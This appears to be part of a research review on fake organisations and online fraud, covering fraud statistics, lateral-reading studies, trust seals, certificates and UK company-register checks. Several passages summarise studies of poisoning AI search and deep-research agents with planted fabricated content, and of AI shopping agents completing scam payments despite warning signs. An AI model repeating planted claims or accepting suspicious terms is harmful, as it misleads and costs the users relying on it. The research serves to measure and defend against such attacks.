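The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI. This count misses victims who didn't recognize a synthetic portrait or a machine-written message. It may also include people who invested in a fake "AI trading" scheme that fraudsters set up without using AI. The FBI takes the gap between AI-related and total investment losses as proof that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. It may be right, but the gap would look the same if most of those frauds had not used AI.

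### Why the figures can't isolate AI's effect

Many victims never report a fraud. Lois Greisman, an FTC official, told Congress in March 2026 that reported losses are "just a fraction" of real ones, according to The Daily Hodl (2026). A change in people's willingness to report can therefore look like a change in crime. If the share of losses that victims report rises from 10 to 13 percent, the official figure goes up by 30 percent with no extra fraud, which is close to the 32 percent rise in investment fraud losses reported to the FBI in 2025.

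Greisman also said that the increase since 2020 came largely from more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. That points more to frauds that work on a few victims for a long time than to large numbers of cheaply made fake shops.

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment fraud. Victims must make a claim to get a refund, so they now have more reason to report the fraud.

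The figures also change after publication, which can erase an apparent trend. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*, which used UK Finance's 2025 edition, put push payment losses for 2024 at just over £450 million and reported a 20 percent fall in cases. The 2026 edition gives £484 million for the same year and shows almost no fall in cases.

UK Finance records an investment fraud loss when a bank confirms the fraud, but victims may take years to realize what has happened. Some losses in the 2025 figures therefore come from frauds that began in 2023 or earlier, with the tools available then.

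Other things changed over the same years. Cryptocurrency schemes accounted for $7.2 billion of the investment fraud losses the FBI recorded for 2025, and cryptocurrency lets fraudsters collect money without a bank account. In Britain, the number of fraudulent payments sent abroad doubled in a year. UK Finance blames advertisements and posts on social media for the growth in investment scams. It has an interest in that explanation, because its members have to refund victims and it wants technology companies to share the cost. Its own data are less clear, since the share of push payment cases that began online fell from 78 percent in 2022 to 66 percent in 2025, while the share with no known origin rose from 1 to 11 percent.

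These reports don't separate victims who saw a fake website or staff page from those who didn't. Until someone collects that information, loss figures can show that a type of fraud is growing, but not whether cheap forgery is the reason.

### Was the front ever the bottleneck?

*The Generative AI Paradox* describes a "cost collapse" in deception. Work that used to take a designer, a video editor or a voice actor now takes a written prompt. More people can therefore attempt fraud, start sooner, and keep trying new versions until one looks right. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not measure how much any fraudster saved.

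A sceptic could argue that fronts were already cheap. Madbird's invented managers cost almost nothing in 2020, and car escrow scammers succeeded with stock photographs. British payment firms seem to take a similar view. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) reports them saying that fraud was becoming more sophisticated but not changing fundamentally, and was growing roughly in line with the number of payments. Their comments were anecdotal and covered only open banking payments, which customers make straight from a bank account through another company's service.

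The made-up accounts suggest that the sceptic is mostly right about large investment frauds but mostly wrong about small shops. Even a large fraud, though, may gain more from cheap fronts than it saves on web design. Suppose the fake investment firm tries 20 versions of its website and finds one that persuades 1.5 percent of visitors to get in touch, up from 1 percent for the original. It can then find the same number of victims with £100,000 of advertising instead of £150,000. That £50,000 saving is more than eight times what it saves on the front itself. Honest companies routinely test their websites this way, but nobody has measured how much fraudsters gain from it.

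The sceptic's argument also covers only fraud losses. Even if those never change, honest new companies can lose business because of cheap forgery, and crime statistics won't include that loss.

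## Studies of checking an organization through outside sources

A saver who can't tell from a website whether a new broker is honest or fake can check other sources. Peter Mackenzie did this by letter, and two Madbird employees did it with Street View and an image search. Researchers have since watched people who check websites for a living and tried to teach their method to others.

### How fact checkers judge a website

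In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) observed 45 people thinking aloud as they judged live websites. Ten were historians with doctorates, ten were professional fact checkers and 25 were first-year Stanford students. All were free to leave a site and search the web.

One task used articles about bullying from two American doctors' organizations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and is the world's largest professional organization of paediatricians. The American College of Pediatricians broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and has an estimated 200 to 500 members. The College's site had an official-looking logo, and its article had an abstract and a list of references.

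Fact checkers left the College's page after about half a minute on average. One left after eight seconds, searched for the organization's name, and read about the split on Wikipedia. When he returned to the article, he noticed its advice that schools should not single out any group, which he took to refer to gay pupils and pupils of colour. He said he would never have known that from the article alone.

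All ten fact checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Many of the historians would not choose between the two, and 60 percent of the students chose the College. Nine students never left the College's page, and one trusted it because of "how official it looks". Seven historians commented on the College's references, which made it look credible by association. Several were reassured to see the journal *Pediatrics*, which the rival Academy publishes.

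Another task used an article on minimumwage.com, which argued that higher wages would raise food prices and eliminate jobs. The site describes itself as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, supposedly a nonpartisan research organization. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both the site and the institute, but neither one's website mentions the firm. One fact checker spent six seconds on the article and three on the institute's home page before searching elsewhere. She soon found an account by a New York Times reporter who had visited the institute and seen no sign that it had an office.

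| | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for the College's site, out of 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Average score for minimumwage.com before a hint, out of 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Identified the public relations firm | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Average time to identify it, among those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

Readers who leave a site to check it also need some skill at searching. One historian searched for the website's name and got a page of results from the organization she was investigating. She added the word "conservative", got more of the same, and gave up. Fact checkers tended to read through the list of results before clicking any. On a third task, finding out who had paid for a lawsuit, this made them slightly slower than the students, but they used better sources and were more likely to confirm the answer.

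The groups were small, and two of the historians worked much as the fact checkers did. The websites also belonged to real organizations that had existed for years, so journalists and critics had already written about them. Someone checking a broker that fraudsters invented last month would find no such coverage.

### The College's objection

The American College of Pediatricians' *Commentary on a Stanford University Study* (November 2017) argues that the fact checkers were only "opinion checkers". It says they relied on what others thought of the College, including hostile groups such as the Southern Poverty Law Center, while the historians and students judged the article and its references. The College accuses Wineburg and McGrew of treating trust in it as a mistake because they dislike its views.

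The scoring gives this complaint some support. Participants got no points for a wrong conclusion, and Wineburg and McGrew give as one example the conclusion that the two organizations are equally trustworthy. A historian who read both articles carefully and found both sound could score zero, so the scores on this task partly measure agreement with the researchers.

The minimum wage task doesn't have this problem, because who created the website is a matter of fact. The fact checkers did far better on that task too, but the College doesn't discuss it. The College also overstates how closely the historians examined the evidence, since several judged the references by the names of the journals. Its complaint that the paper had not been peer reviewed is out of date, as Wineburg and McGrew's *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* later appeared in the journal *Teachers College Record*.

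The College is right that lateral reading largely measures reputation, so an honest company with many enemies could look untrustworthy. But reading a company's own text closely is no better a defence against fakes, because the forger wrote the text.

### Trials of teaching lateral reading

In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) tested six one-hour lessons in an urban district's high schools. Over three months, the 271 students who took the lessons improved significantly more at judging online content than the 228 who did not.

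*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) pooled 64 controlled studies of ways to teach people to judge sources. In the 14 studies that taught lateral reading, taught groups did better than untaught groups by an average of 0.55 standard deviations, which would put a typical taught person ahead of about 71 percent of untaught people. The average for all methods was 0.42.

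Results varied so much that a new study of lateral reading could plausibly find an effect anywhere from −0.34 to 1.44. Across all methods, teaching changed how people searched (0.51) more than it improved their judgments of credibility (0.29). A thorough search doesn't help a saver who still trusts the wrong broker. Longer courses in lateral reading had larger effects, with an increase of about 0.10 for each extra 100 minutes.

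The gains may not last. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a trial with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 German adults. Learning to read laterally reduced their trust in untrustworthy news outlets, but the overall improvements were small. Two weeks later, the control group had also improved, and the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the groups.

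Motivation seems to matter as well as training. In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, paying people for correct answers helped them judge scientific content, even when it was highly technical. A reward did not help people spot deepfakes in the 2021 experiment that Kim and Kim cite. Perhaps extra effort helps more when there is something to look up. The lateral reading study also tested a pop-up that recommended the technique, but participants could ignore it, so the results don't directly show how much the technique helped.

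### When searching makes people believe false stories

A search can also leave people worse informed. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged news articles that professional fact checkers had also rated. In the first, encouraging people to search online made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19 percent. In the other four, the increase was 6.6 to 10.7 percentage points.

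In the second experiment, people rated an article, searched, and then rated it again. Of those who had first called a false article false, 17.6 percent changed their answer to true. Only 5.8 percent of those who had first called it true changed their answer to false.

In the fifth experiment, a browser plug-in recorded each person's Google results. Searching raised belief in false articles among people whose results included a fair number of unreliable news sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. People typed different searches, so this comparison can't prove that the unreliable sites caused the increase.

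The words people searched for greatly affected the results. Searches for a false article's headline or web address returned at least one unreliable site 77 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for other searches. For an article that warned of an "engineered famine", 63 percent of searches that included "engineered" returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did.

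Researchers use the term "data void" for a topic or search term about which there is little reliable information. An invented company's name can easily be a data void, since at first only the forgers have written about the company. Anyone who searches for that name alone is in the same position as the historian who found only pages by the organization she was investigating.

Searching also raised belief in true stories, by 15 points in the fifth experiment. Across the experiments, the increase was larger for stories from obscure or poorly regarded sites than for those from mainstream ones. An honest but little-known company might benefit from a search in the same way.

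*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* points in the opposite direction. After searching online, 104 people found misleading videos less credible, and the average score for content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. One of Aslett's experiments was also about Covid, so the topic alone can't explain the disagreement. Aslett's participants were checking a story, while a lateral reader first asks who published it, so the results don't show that lateral reading fails.

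### Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals

In 2026, ProPublica journalists were investigating the head of a Texas refinery start-up. After weeks of reading lawsuits, property records and company filings, they were convinced that he was struggling to fund a single project. Then they looked up another company he had incorporated, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. Its website claimed more than 850 employees and storage for 28 million barrels of oil at six sites around the world, and the journalists briefly feared that they had missed a major business.

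They first searched for the executives and found no trace of the chief executive, Sarah Jenkins, or the technology chief, David Chen. Both names are common, but they also found no trace of the vice president for sustainability, Sofia Rossi, whose name is more distinctive. The links to the executives' LinkedIn profiles were dead.

The company's Texas telephone numbers were also listed online for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a gynaecologist's office. When the journalists called, none of the Texas numbers worked, nor did those for the Netherlands, Singapore and China. The site's code contained a leftover message about an unfinished feature: "You can request it in your next prompt!" The web domain dated from the same year and led to Hostinger, which sells an AI website builder for $2.99 a month.

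Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary shown with search results, still described the company as if its website were true. When a journalist searched for an award the company claimed to have won, the summary listed Brownsville among recent winners and mentioned its "rapid expansion". A reader could mistake these answers for two confirmations, although both probably came from the company's own site.

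Like Madbird, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals was a registered company. Google said that there may be no high-quality information to match uncommon searches like these, which is roughly what "data void" means. A lawyer for the refinery start-up wrote to Hostinger to demand that the site stop using the start-up's office address, and said the start-up had no connection with the site. Hostinger took the site down after ProPublica got in touch.

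Nobody has established who built the site or why. ProPublica wondered whether someone malicious had found the company's registration, whether a test page had gone online by mistake, or whether someone had meant the site to convince a particular reader. ProPublica reported no victims.

The journalists' failure to find the executives was strong evidence because the company claimed to be so large. To use invented figures, suppose that 80 percent of fake companies leave no outside trace, compared with 1 percent of real companies with 850 employees and 60 percent of real start-ups with two employees. Finding no trace would then multiply the odds that the large company is fake by 80, but the odds that the start-up is fake by only 1.3. A forger who claims to run a small family shop is therefore much harder to catch this way.

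### Planting claims in search results and AI answers

The Brownsville claims may have reached Google's summary by accident, but people can also plant claims deliberately. ProPublica describes a BBC reporter who published an invented article naming himself the best technology journalist at eating hot dogs. Google's AI and ChatGPT soon repeated the claim.

*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes (2026)* explains that a planted claim reaches an answer only if the search engine ranks its page highly enough to retrieve it and the language model then uses the claim. A false claim about a famous company has to compete with thousands of accurate pages, but a claim about an invented company may have no competition, so the search engine retrieves it almost automatically.

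A forger can write text in a form that language models tend to repeat. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content (2026)* tested AI agents that search the web and compile reports, using short paragraphs about fictional brands written by a model. Each paragraph had to cover many related questions, name the brand several times and include signs of trustworthiness. As the title indicates, material that ordinary users can post can mislead such agents.

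*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning (2026)* describes three levels of effort for planting a claim about a fabricated entity. The lowest is a personal or community post that asserts the claim. The next is a guide or ranking that mentions it among other things. The highest is a set of ratings, certifications, reports and user feedback that all appear to support it. A reader or agent then has to work out whether those sources are independent of one another, the same problem Axact's students faced.

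Reviews are an obvious target for forgery. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search (2026)* cites earlier research showing that many AI search engines rely heavily on third-party reviews for questions about products and services. Their answers can change when someone repeats the same question, so two customers who check the same shop may learn different things. Websites that block the crawler Google uses to collect pages for its AI are less likely to appear as sources in AI answers. If a newspaper that exposed a fraud blocks the crawler, a summary may leave out the exposé and still cite the fraudsters' own site.

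ProPublica also mentions an analysis, reported by The New York Times, that found Google's AI Overviews accurate about nine times out of ten. Google said the analysis had "serious holes". Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar companies, because an average across many kinds of questions can hide poor results where reliable sources are scarce. *Synthetic Sources? (2026)* describes a related concern among experts and journalists that AI search engines will fill such gaps with AI-generated pages.

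In Fearon's model, planted pages could cancel the benefit of quicker checking. In the earlier example, one mimic in five passed a £20 check, and mimics made up 1.25 percent of honest-looking parties. If lateral reading halves the cost of a check, that share falls to about 0.6 percent. If planted pages then let three mimics in five pass, the share returns to 1.25 percent, as long as targets still check only some parties.

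### AI agents that judge sellers

Some people now leave the whole purchase to an AI agent, so the agent must judge whether a seller is genuine. *ScamWorld* rebuilt 363 reported scam websites in 26 languages and gave agents ordinary tasks to complete on them. Depending on the model, agents went through with the fraudulent transaction on 11 to 35 percent of the sites.

Agents were more willing to make payments than to hand over passwords or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Some noticed suspicious terms but treated the user's request as permission to accept them. One agent sent a $150 rental deposit to a private individual even though the website stated that the deposit would not count towards the rent.

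Several of the models were their makers' smaller, cheaper versions, so stronger ones might do better. But the test was also easier than real shopping in one respect, because the researchers made sure that every scam site displayed a warning sign before payment. They had to add the sign themselves on about half of the sites. An actual scam shop may show nothing wrong until the goods fail to arrive. The results therefore measure how agents respond to evidence on the page, and show little about whether they would look up a seller elsewhere.

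In another case from *ScamWorld*, a sponsored link at the top of Google's results led to a fake ALDI shop selling a television on wheels, but Google's AI Overview correctly showed that ALDI did not sell one. A fake ALDI's claims are easier to contradict than an invented shop's because there is plenty of reliable information about ALDI.

Honest sellers can be hard for AI agents to assess. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study of four large merchants' websites. Three refused access to agents that identified themselves. None published enough detail to confirm that a purchase would meet a buyer's instructions, because each left either the total price or a refund term unclear. A fake shop has good reason to admit agents and publish complete terms, since it doesn't intend to honour them. An agent that favours sellers with accessible, detailed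 websites could therefore steer its user towards a fake shop.

### Which sources an organization can write to

An outside source is a good test of an organization only if the organization can't easily change what the source contains.

| Outside check | Can the organization influence the answer? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI search summary | Yes, through its own site and planted pages | Can make one claim look like several |
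| Reviews and forum posts | Yes, under other names | Praise is almost free to write |
| Professional profiles | Yes | Anyone can invent a career |
| Press coverage | Partly, by pitching stories | Small firms may have none |
| Age of the web domain | Only by buying an old domain | Honest new firms have new domains too |
| Search for a picture or telephone number | It can't erase earlier uses elsewhere | Finds only reused material |
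| Street View or a visit | Hardly | May not show who rents a room inside |
| Enquiry to a named client or university | No, if that body is real and independent | The body may not reply |

Official registers are harder to write to than review sites, though they can contain false statements too.

Even a source that an organization can add to may contain bad news about it. Fraudsters can post praise on a review site, but they usually can't delete a victim's complaint. A saver learns little from finding only praise, because a fake broker could have written it, but a detailed complaint is a good reason to stop and investigate, even though a malicious competitor could have written it.

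Complaints appear only after someone has lost money or become suspicious, so they can't protect a fake company's first customers. Those customers need a source that can answer immediately. On the day Madbird opened, for example, Nike and the other brands on its client list could have denied working with the agency.

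## Evidence on registers, certificates and trust seals

People can use an official register to check a company on the day it opens, before anyone has complained. Trust seals and website certificates should make checking easier still, because someone else has already done it and the visitor only has to look at the result. How far to rely on any of them depends on what the verifier checks, who pays the verifier, whether users look, and how fraudsters have got round the checks.

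### Who applies for a trust seal

TRUSTe and BBBOnLine issued the best-known seals on American websites in the 2000s. Sites applied for a seal, paid up to about $8,000 a year, and displayed it on their registration and checkout pages. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with these seals were more trustworthy than sites without them.

Edelman compared the lists of certified sites with safety ratings for about half a million popular websites. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically visited sites, entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

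| | Trustworthy sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is a reason to trust a site only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy),

meaning that good sites are more likely to have it than bad ones. TRUSTe's seal failed this test. About 0.17 percent of the trustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.38 percent of the untrustworthy ones, so a well-informed visitor would have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal. The result held when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

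Economists call this adverse selection, where an offer attracts the people its provider least wants, as when bad drivers want the most car insurance. A famous shop gains little from a seal, while a site that customers might otherwise avoid gains a lot. TRUSTe earned a fee only when it approved a site, and it relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It had also received 3,416 user complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything.

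TRUSTe's members became less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 sites it certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings. By January 2006 it had 1,554 members, and 3.4 percent were untrustworthy. (The 5.4 percent in the table covers only popular sites.) The founding members were reputable companies that hoped to avoid regulation. Edelman suggests that later members benefited from the good name those companies had given the seal, because users were slow to notice the change.

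TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study that 12 percent of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Both the study and TRUSTe could be right. If all the rejected applicants were untrustworthy, about 17 percent of all applicants were, nearly seven times the rate among sites without the seal. TRUSTe would have rejected most of the untrustworthy applicants, but the sites it certified would still have been less trustworthy than average.

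BBBOnLine was stricter, accepting only members of a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record of handling complaints. But checking took so long that it issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the privacy seal to new applicants. Its better results may also be due to chance, since they are based on three bad sites out of 287, and Edelman's estimate for sites with downloads or forms is in the opposite direction.

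SiteAdvisor measured junk mail and spyware, so the study provides little evidence about invented organizations. A mimic could have copied TRUSTe's logo without applying for the seal. The experiment with an invented shop selling music players suggested that a seal can raise trust in a shop its issuer has never heard of.

### Certificates that name a company

A website certificate is harder to copy than a logo, because the browser checks it. An ordinary certificate shows only that whoever asked for it controls the web domain, and a fraudster can get one for his own domain in minutes. The issuer of an extended validation certificate also ties the domain to a legal entity. The site's owner pays extra, and the checks take days or weeks. For sites with these certificates, browsers used to display the entity's name and country beside the web address.

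In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll incorporated a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained an extended validation certificate in that name, for less than $200 in total. The payments company Stripe is incorporated in Delaware, and a business in one American state can usually take a name already used in another. Everything in Carroll's certificate was true, and a visitor could have told the two companies apart only by knowing where the payments company was incorporated.

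Few visitors would have been looking at the company name. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) describes a field experiment in Google's Chrome browser. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the name from 1 percent of its users, with another 1 percent as a control group. Each group contained millions of people. If users relied on the name, those who couldn't see it should have left pages sooner, submitted fewer forms, downloaded fewer files and used their saved card details less often.

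The researchers found no significant change in most of these measures. People who could see the name were more likely to click on it, which opened a box with details of the connection. Visits to one of the 20 most popular sites with these certificates fell slightly when the name disappeared, but chance alone would produce about one such result among 20 sites at the usual 5 percent threshold.

Chrome's users were visiting genuine sites at the correct addresses, so they had nothing else to make them suspicious. Someone who had already noticed an odd web address might have looked for the company name and noticed that it was missing. Still, the experiment shows that an otherwise perfect copy of a site would fool almost as many people without the certificate as with it. This fits Fogg's theory, in which a missing detail is hard to notice.

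Thompson and colleagues also surveyed more than 1,800 people in the United States and Britain, partly to find out whether an attack like Carroll's would work. They found no evidence that the company name affected how comfortable people felt about logging in. Even people who read the name could have drawn the wrong conclusion. For example, the certificate for mint.com, a personal finance site, named the site's owner, Intuit Inc., instead of the brand its customers knew.

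Safari had already stopped showing the name, and Chrome and Firefox moved it out of the address bar later in 2019. Thompson and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the user, such as a full-page notice, over signs of safety that people have to notice.

### What incorporation shows

Carroll's certificate was only as informative as the Kentucky register behind it. Incorporation shows that someone sent in a form and a registrar accepted it, not that the company has customers, money or a licence. Until recently, incorporation in Britain didn't even show that the directors existed.

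Companies House, the British company register, long lacked the power to verify what people sent it. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) notes that the register has listed Jesus Christ and Darth Vader as company directors, although users searched it 16 billion times in 2025. Most false entries were less obvious. Which? reports that in the year to April 2022, Companies House received 2,432 requests to remove directors who said they had never agreed to serve, and 10,387 requests to change a disputed company address. Many of those addresses were ordinary homes. Biometric Update's *UK business registry says ‘yes, chef’ to hundreds of cloned IDs* reports that more than 750 fake firms joined the register within six weeks, some in the names of celebrity chefs such as Heston Blumenthal.

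Since March 2024 Companies House has had more power to remove such entries. By May 2026 it had removed 145,000 company addresses, 115,000 addresses of directors and other officers, and 73,000 incorporation documents that it suspected were filed without the consent of the people named in them. Anyone who searched the register could see the false entries until they were removed.

### Identity checks on British directors

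Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to prove their identity before taking up the post. Companies House (2025) explains that most can do this online in minutes, for free, using a passport or driving licence or by answering security questions. Others go through an authorised agent. Each person receives a personal code and must give it for every company role they hold, which helps Companies House link one person's directorships and catch people whom a court has banned. The rules also cover "people with significant control", who own or control a company. Existing directors had to verify when their company filed its next annual statement, during a 12-month transition period.

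Many people left identity verification late. Geary (2026), in *Millions of directors still unverified*, reports that 55 percent of directors and 42 percent of people with significant control had verified by the end of June 2026. Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, reports that by 11 November, 88.1 percent of companies had met the requirements and another 11.4 percent were on a route to compliance or enforcement. The register holds about 5.5 million companies, so roughly 650,000 had not complied. The 12 million appointments in Salvador's title are posts, so someone with ten directorships is counted ten times.

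Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that identity checks had led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and exposed 14,000 inaccurate addresses of people with significant control. These corrections make the register more accurate, but they may mostly fix honest people's mistakes.

A high compliance rate is weak evidence against fraud, because honest companies are the most likely to comply. If 1 percent of companies were fraudulent and none of them had complied, frauds would make up about 8 percent of the companies that had not complied. Companies House plans to mark overdue checks on the public register. On these figures, the mark would be a useful warning, although most of the companies that received it would be honest.

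Fraudsters who want to avoid the mark can find a real person to act as director. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, describes two companies that cold-called people in their seventies and eighties, told them their computers were faulty, and charged them for IT services that did not exist. The Insolvency Service, the government agency that shut the companies down, believed they operated from India. The names on the register belonged to very elderly nominees, one aged 88. An identity check can confirm that a nominee exists, but not that the nominee runs the company. Forging a director now costs whatever a fraudster must spend to borrow or hire a real person, and the West Middlesex did that for £105 a year.

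The check would not have stopped Madbird either, because its owner was a real person who could have shown his passport, and nobody verifies the people on a team page.

### Penalties and gaps

The Insolvency Service's first prosecutions over identity checks led to small fines. According to its *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026), a London court fined three directors £80, £166 and £307, plus costs, in September 2026. Two had kept acting as directors without verifying their identities, and the third had let one of them do so. Spotlight on Corruption puts the maximum fine for failing to verify at £2,000. That is 2 percent of the fake investment firm's profit in the made-up accounts described earlier.

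Fraud carries much heavier penalties, but only people the police can reach are likely to face them. Before the checks began, Tax Policy Associates argued that a director abroad who files false information faces no practical consequences, because he can ignore a fine and nobody will prosecute him.

As of June 2026 the government had set no date for identity checks on limited partnerships, companies that act as directors of other companies, or the officers of companies that control other companies. Checks on the people who file documents had slipped to November 2026 at the earliest, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Identity verification* (2026).

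A register also has to control who can change an entry after the checks. Companies House's *WebFiling issue* (2026) describes a software fault that lasted from 11 October 2025 to 13 March 2026. Anyone with an account who followed a particular sequence of steps could see directors' home addresses and file documents, including changes of director, for companies that weren't theirs. Companies House found a very small number of unauthorized views or attempted changes, which it believes are linked. The fault overlapped with the first four months of compulsory identity checks, when a fraudster could in principle have taken over the entry of an honest company with a long history. Such an entry is worth more to a fraudster than one for a new company of his own.

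### Ownership reporting in the United States

The United States has moved in the opposite direction. The Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to tell FinCEN, the U.S. Treasury's financial crime unit, who owned or controlled them. The government suspended this requirement for American companies in March 2025, and in 2026 the Treasury announced that the exemption is permanent (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). FinCEN will also delete what Americans had already reported. The rule took effect on 14 August 2026, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026).

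Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners, but companies formed in an American state are exempt, even if foreigners own them. North Korean hackers formed one such company, the fake employer BlockNovas, in New Mexico.

The Treasury argues that millions of law-abiding owners had to do burdensome paperwork, and that dropping it does not compromise national security. The change makes little direct difference to someone deciding whether to trust a company, because the ownership database was never public. It mainly affects investigators and banks. The public can consult the state's record of incorporation, but that often doesn't name the owners.

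### Digital identifiers and business wallets

A clone firm can copy a company's legal entity identifier as easily as its name. Regulators introduced this 20-character code after the 2008 financial crisis so that banks could identify companies across borders, and anyone can look one up for free.

A newer version, the verifiable legal entity identifier, adds a digital signature. Software can use it to check that a document came from the company and that the person who signed it holds the position they claim. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed business wallets, which would let companies store official credentials and present them to public bodies and each other in a similar way.

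This kind of signature is very difficult to forge because making one requires a secret key that only the company should have. But a signature doesn't correct the underlying record, so a company with an 88-year-old nominee as its director could still obtain a valid one. The Chrome experiment also suggests that people won't notice a missing signature unless their bank or email program checks for it.

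### Real solicitors' numbers on Fiverr

Professional regulators check people more thoroughly than company registries do. The Solicitors Regulation Authority in England and Wales lists qualified solicitors, each with a registration number. Fraudsters are unlikely to get an invented person onto that list, so they impersonate people already on it.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Scammers are using AI to impersonate real lawyers* (2025) found dozens of listings on Fiverr, a website for hiring freelancers, that combined a real solicitor's name and registration number with an AI-generated portrait. The sellers impersonated solicitors at law firms, a global investment bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator. Advertised prices started at $10. When reporters posed as clients, sellers asked for £50 to £150 to draft a confidentiality agreement, and some admitted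 using AI for the work.

A buyer the Bureau calls Eli noticed that one seller's answers "felt like a chatbot", and the seller refused to speak on the phone. Eli looked up the solicitor, rang his law firm and learned that the profile was fake. Until then, the solicitor had not known that anyone was using his name. If Eli had checked only the name and number against the register, both would have matched.

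Fiverr bans AI-generated profile pictures but does not screen people who offer legal services, and it tells buyers to verify the details themselves. Most of the profiles were still online when the Bureau published its findings, although many law firms had asked for them to be removed. The regulator has limited power over the impostors because they are not solicitors. By late November 2025, it had issued more than 1,400 alerts about bogus firms and impersonation.

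Honest solicitors on the site now have to prove they are genuine. One of them, Cullen Gordge, said some clients ask for a video call to confirm who he is. One client's review praised him for being "actually legitimate".

### How common clone firms are

Clone firms use financial registers in the same way. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued 92 warnings about clone firms in 2015, 111 in 2017, 303 in 2018, and 395 in the first ten and a half months of 2020. Most of this growth came before convincing image and text generators were widely available.

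Later FCA figures count warnings about all unauthorized or suspected scam firms, not just clones. The regulator issued 2,240 warnings in 2024 and 2,329 in 2025. Tesseract's *A live list with no memory*, an unofficial analysis of the warnings still on the regulator's website, found that 18.3 percent concerned clones. If that share applied in 2025, there were about 430 clone warnings, hardly more than in 2020. The share may have changed, since Tesseract's figure combines many years and leaves out warnings that the regulator has taken down. The number of warnings also depends on how many frauds people report and how many staff investigate them. Still, these figures give no sign that generative AI has caused a surge in clones. A clone copies its most persuasive cue from a real firm, so it has less need of an AI-made one.

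Some people do check firms. Scottish Legal News' *FCA says first year of five-year strategy delivers strong results* reports an estimated 1.9 million uses of what appears to be the regulator's online tool for checking firms since January 2025. It also says that after an advertising campaign in early 2026, warning messages about firms helped to protect an average of 694 consumers a week, 49 percent more than before. The first figure counts uses rather than people, and people who check are probably more careful than those who don't.

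### Calling the number in the register

The usual remedy for a clone, as Eli worked out, is to contact the real firm through details that the suspected impostor did not supply. This works because a clone can copy everything in the firm's register entry but can't answer calls to the firm's real number. A saver who gets a call from a broker can hang up, type in the regulator's web address, find the firm's entry and ring the number listed there. He should then ask whether the firm employs the caller and is making that offer.

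Checking with a firm through the contact details in its register entry works only if the entry belongs to an honest firm. Fraudsters who incorporate an invented company give the register their own address, so a letter sent there reaches them. A genuine firm may be dishonest, or one of its employees may be running a fraud on the side. The entry may also lack contact details. Companies House publishes an address but no telephone number, and it keeps email addresses private.

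Fraudsters can also pretend to be the regulator. The FCA received almost 5,000 reports of this in six months (Professional Adviser, *FCA impersonation scam reports hit almost 5,000 in six months*). A victim who asks the caller how to verify the firm may be given an accomplice's number. Even a saver who has spoken to the real broker can send money to the wrong account, a problem that banks' payee name checks address.

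Few people would spend half an hour tracing a solicitor for a $10 contract. But the fee may be the smallest part of the loss, because a document certified by an impostor is legally worthless and the client may not find out until he needs it.

### What makes a record hard to forge

Four features matter most: an independent party controls the record, a real person behind the organization has been checked, the record is tied to the website or telephone number the customer is using, and a fraudster loses something by making a false entry.

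| Record | Independent control | Checked person | Link to the channel | Cost of a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
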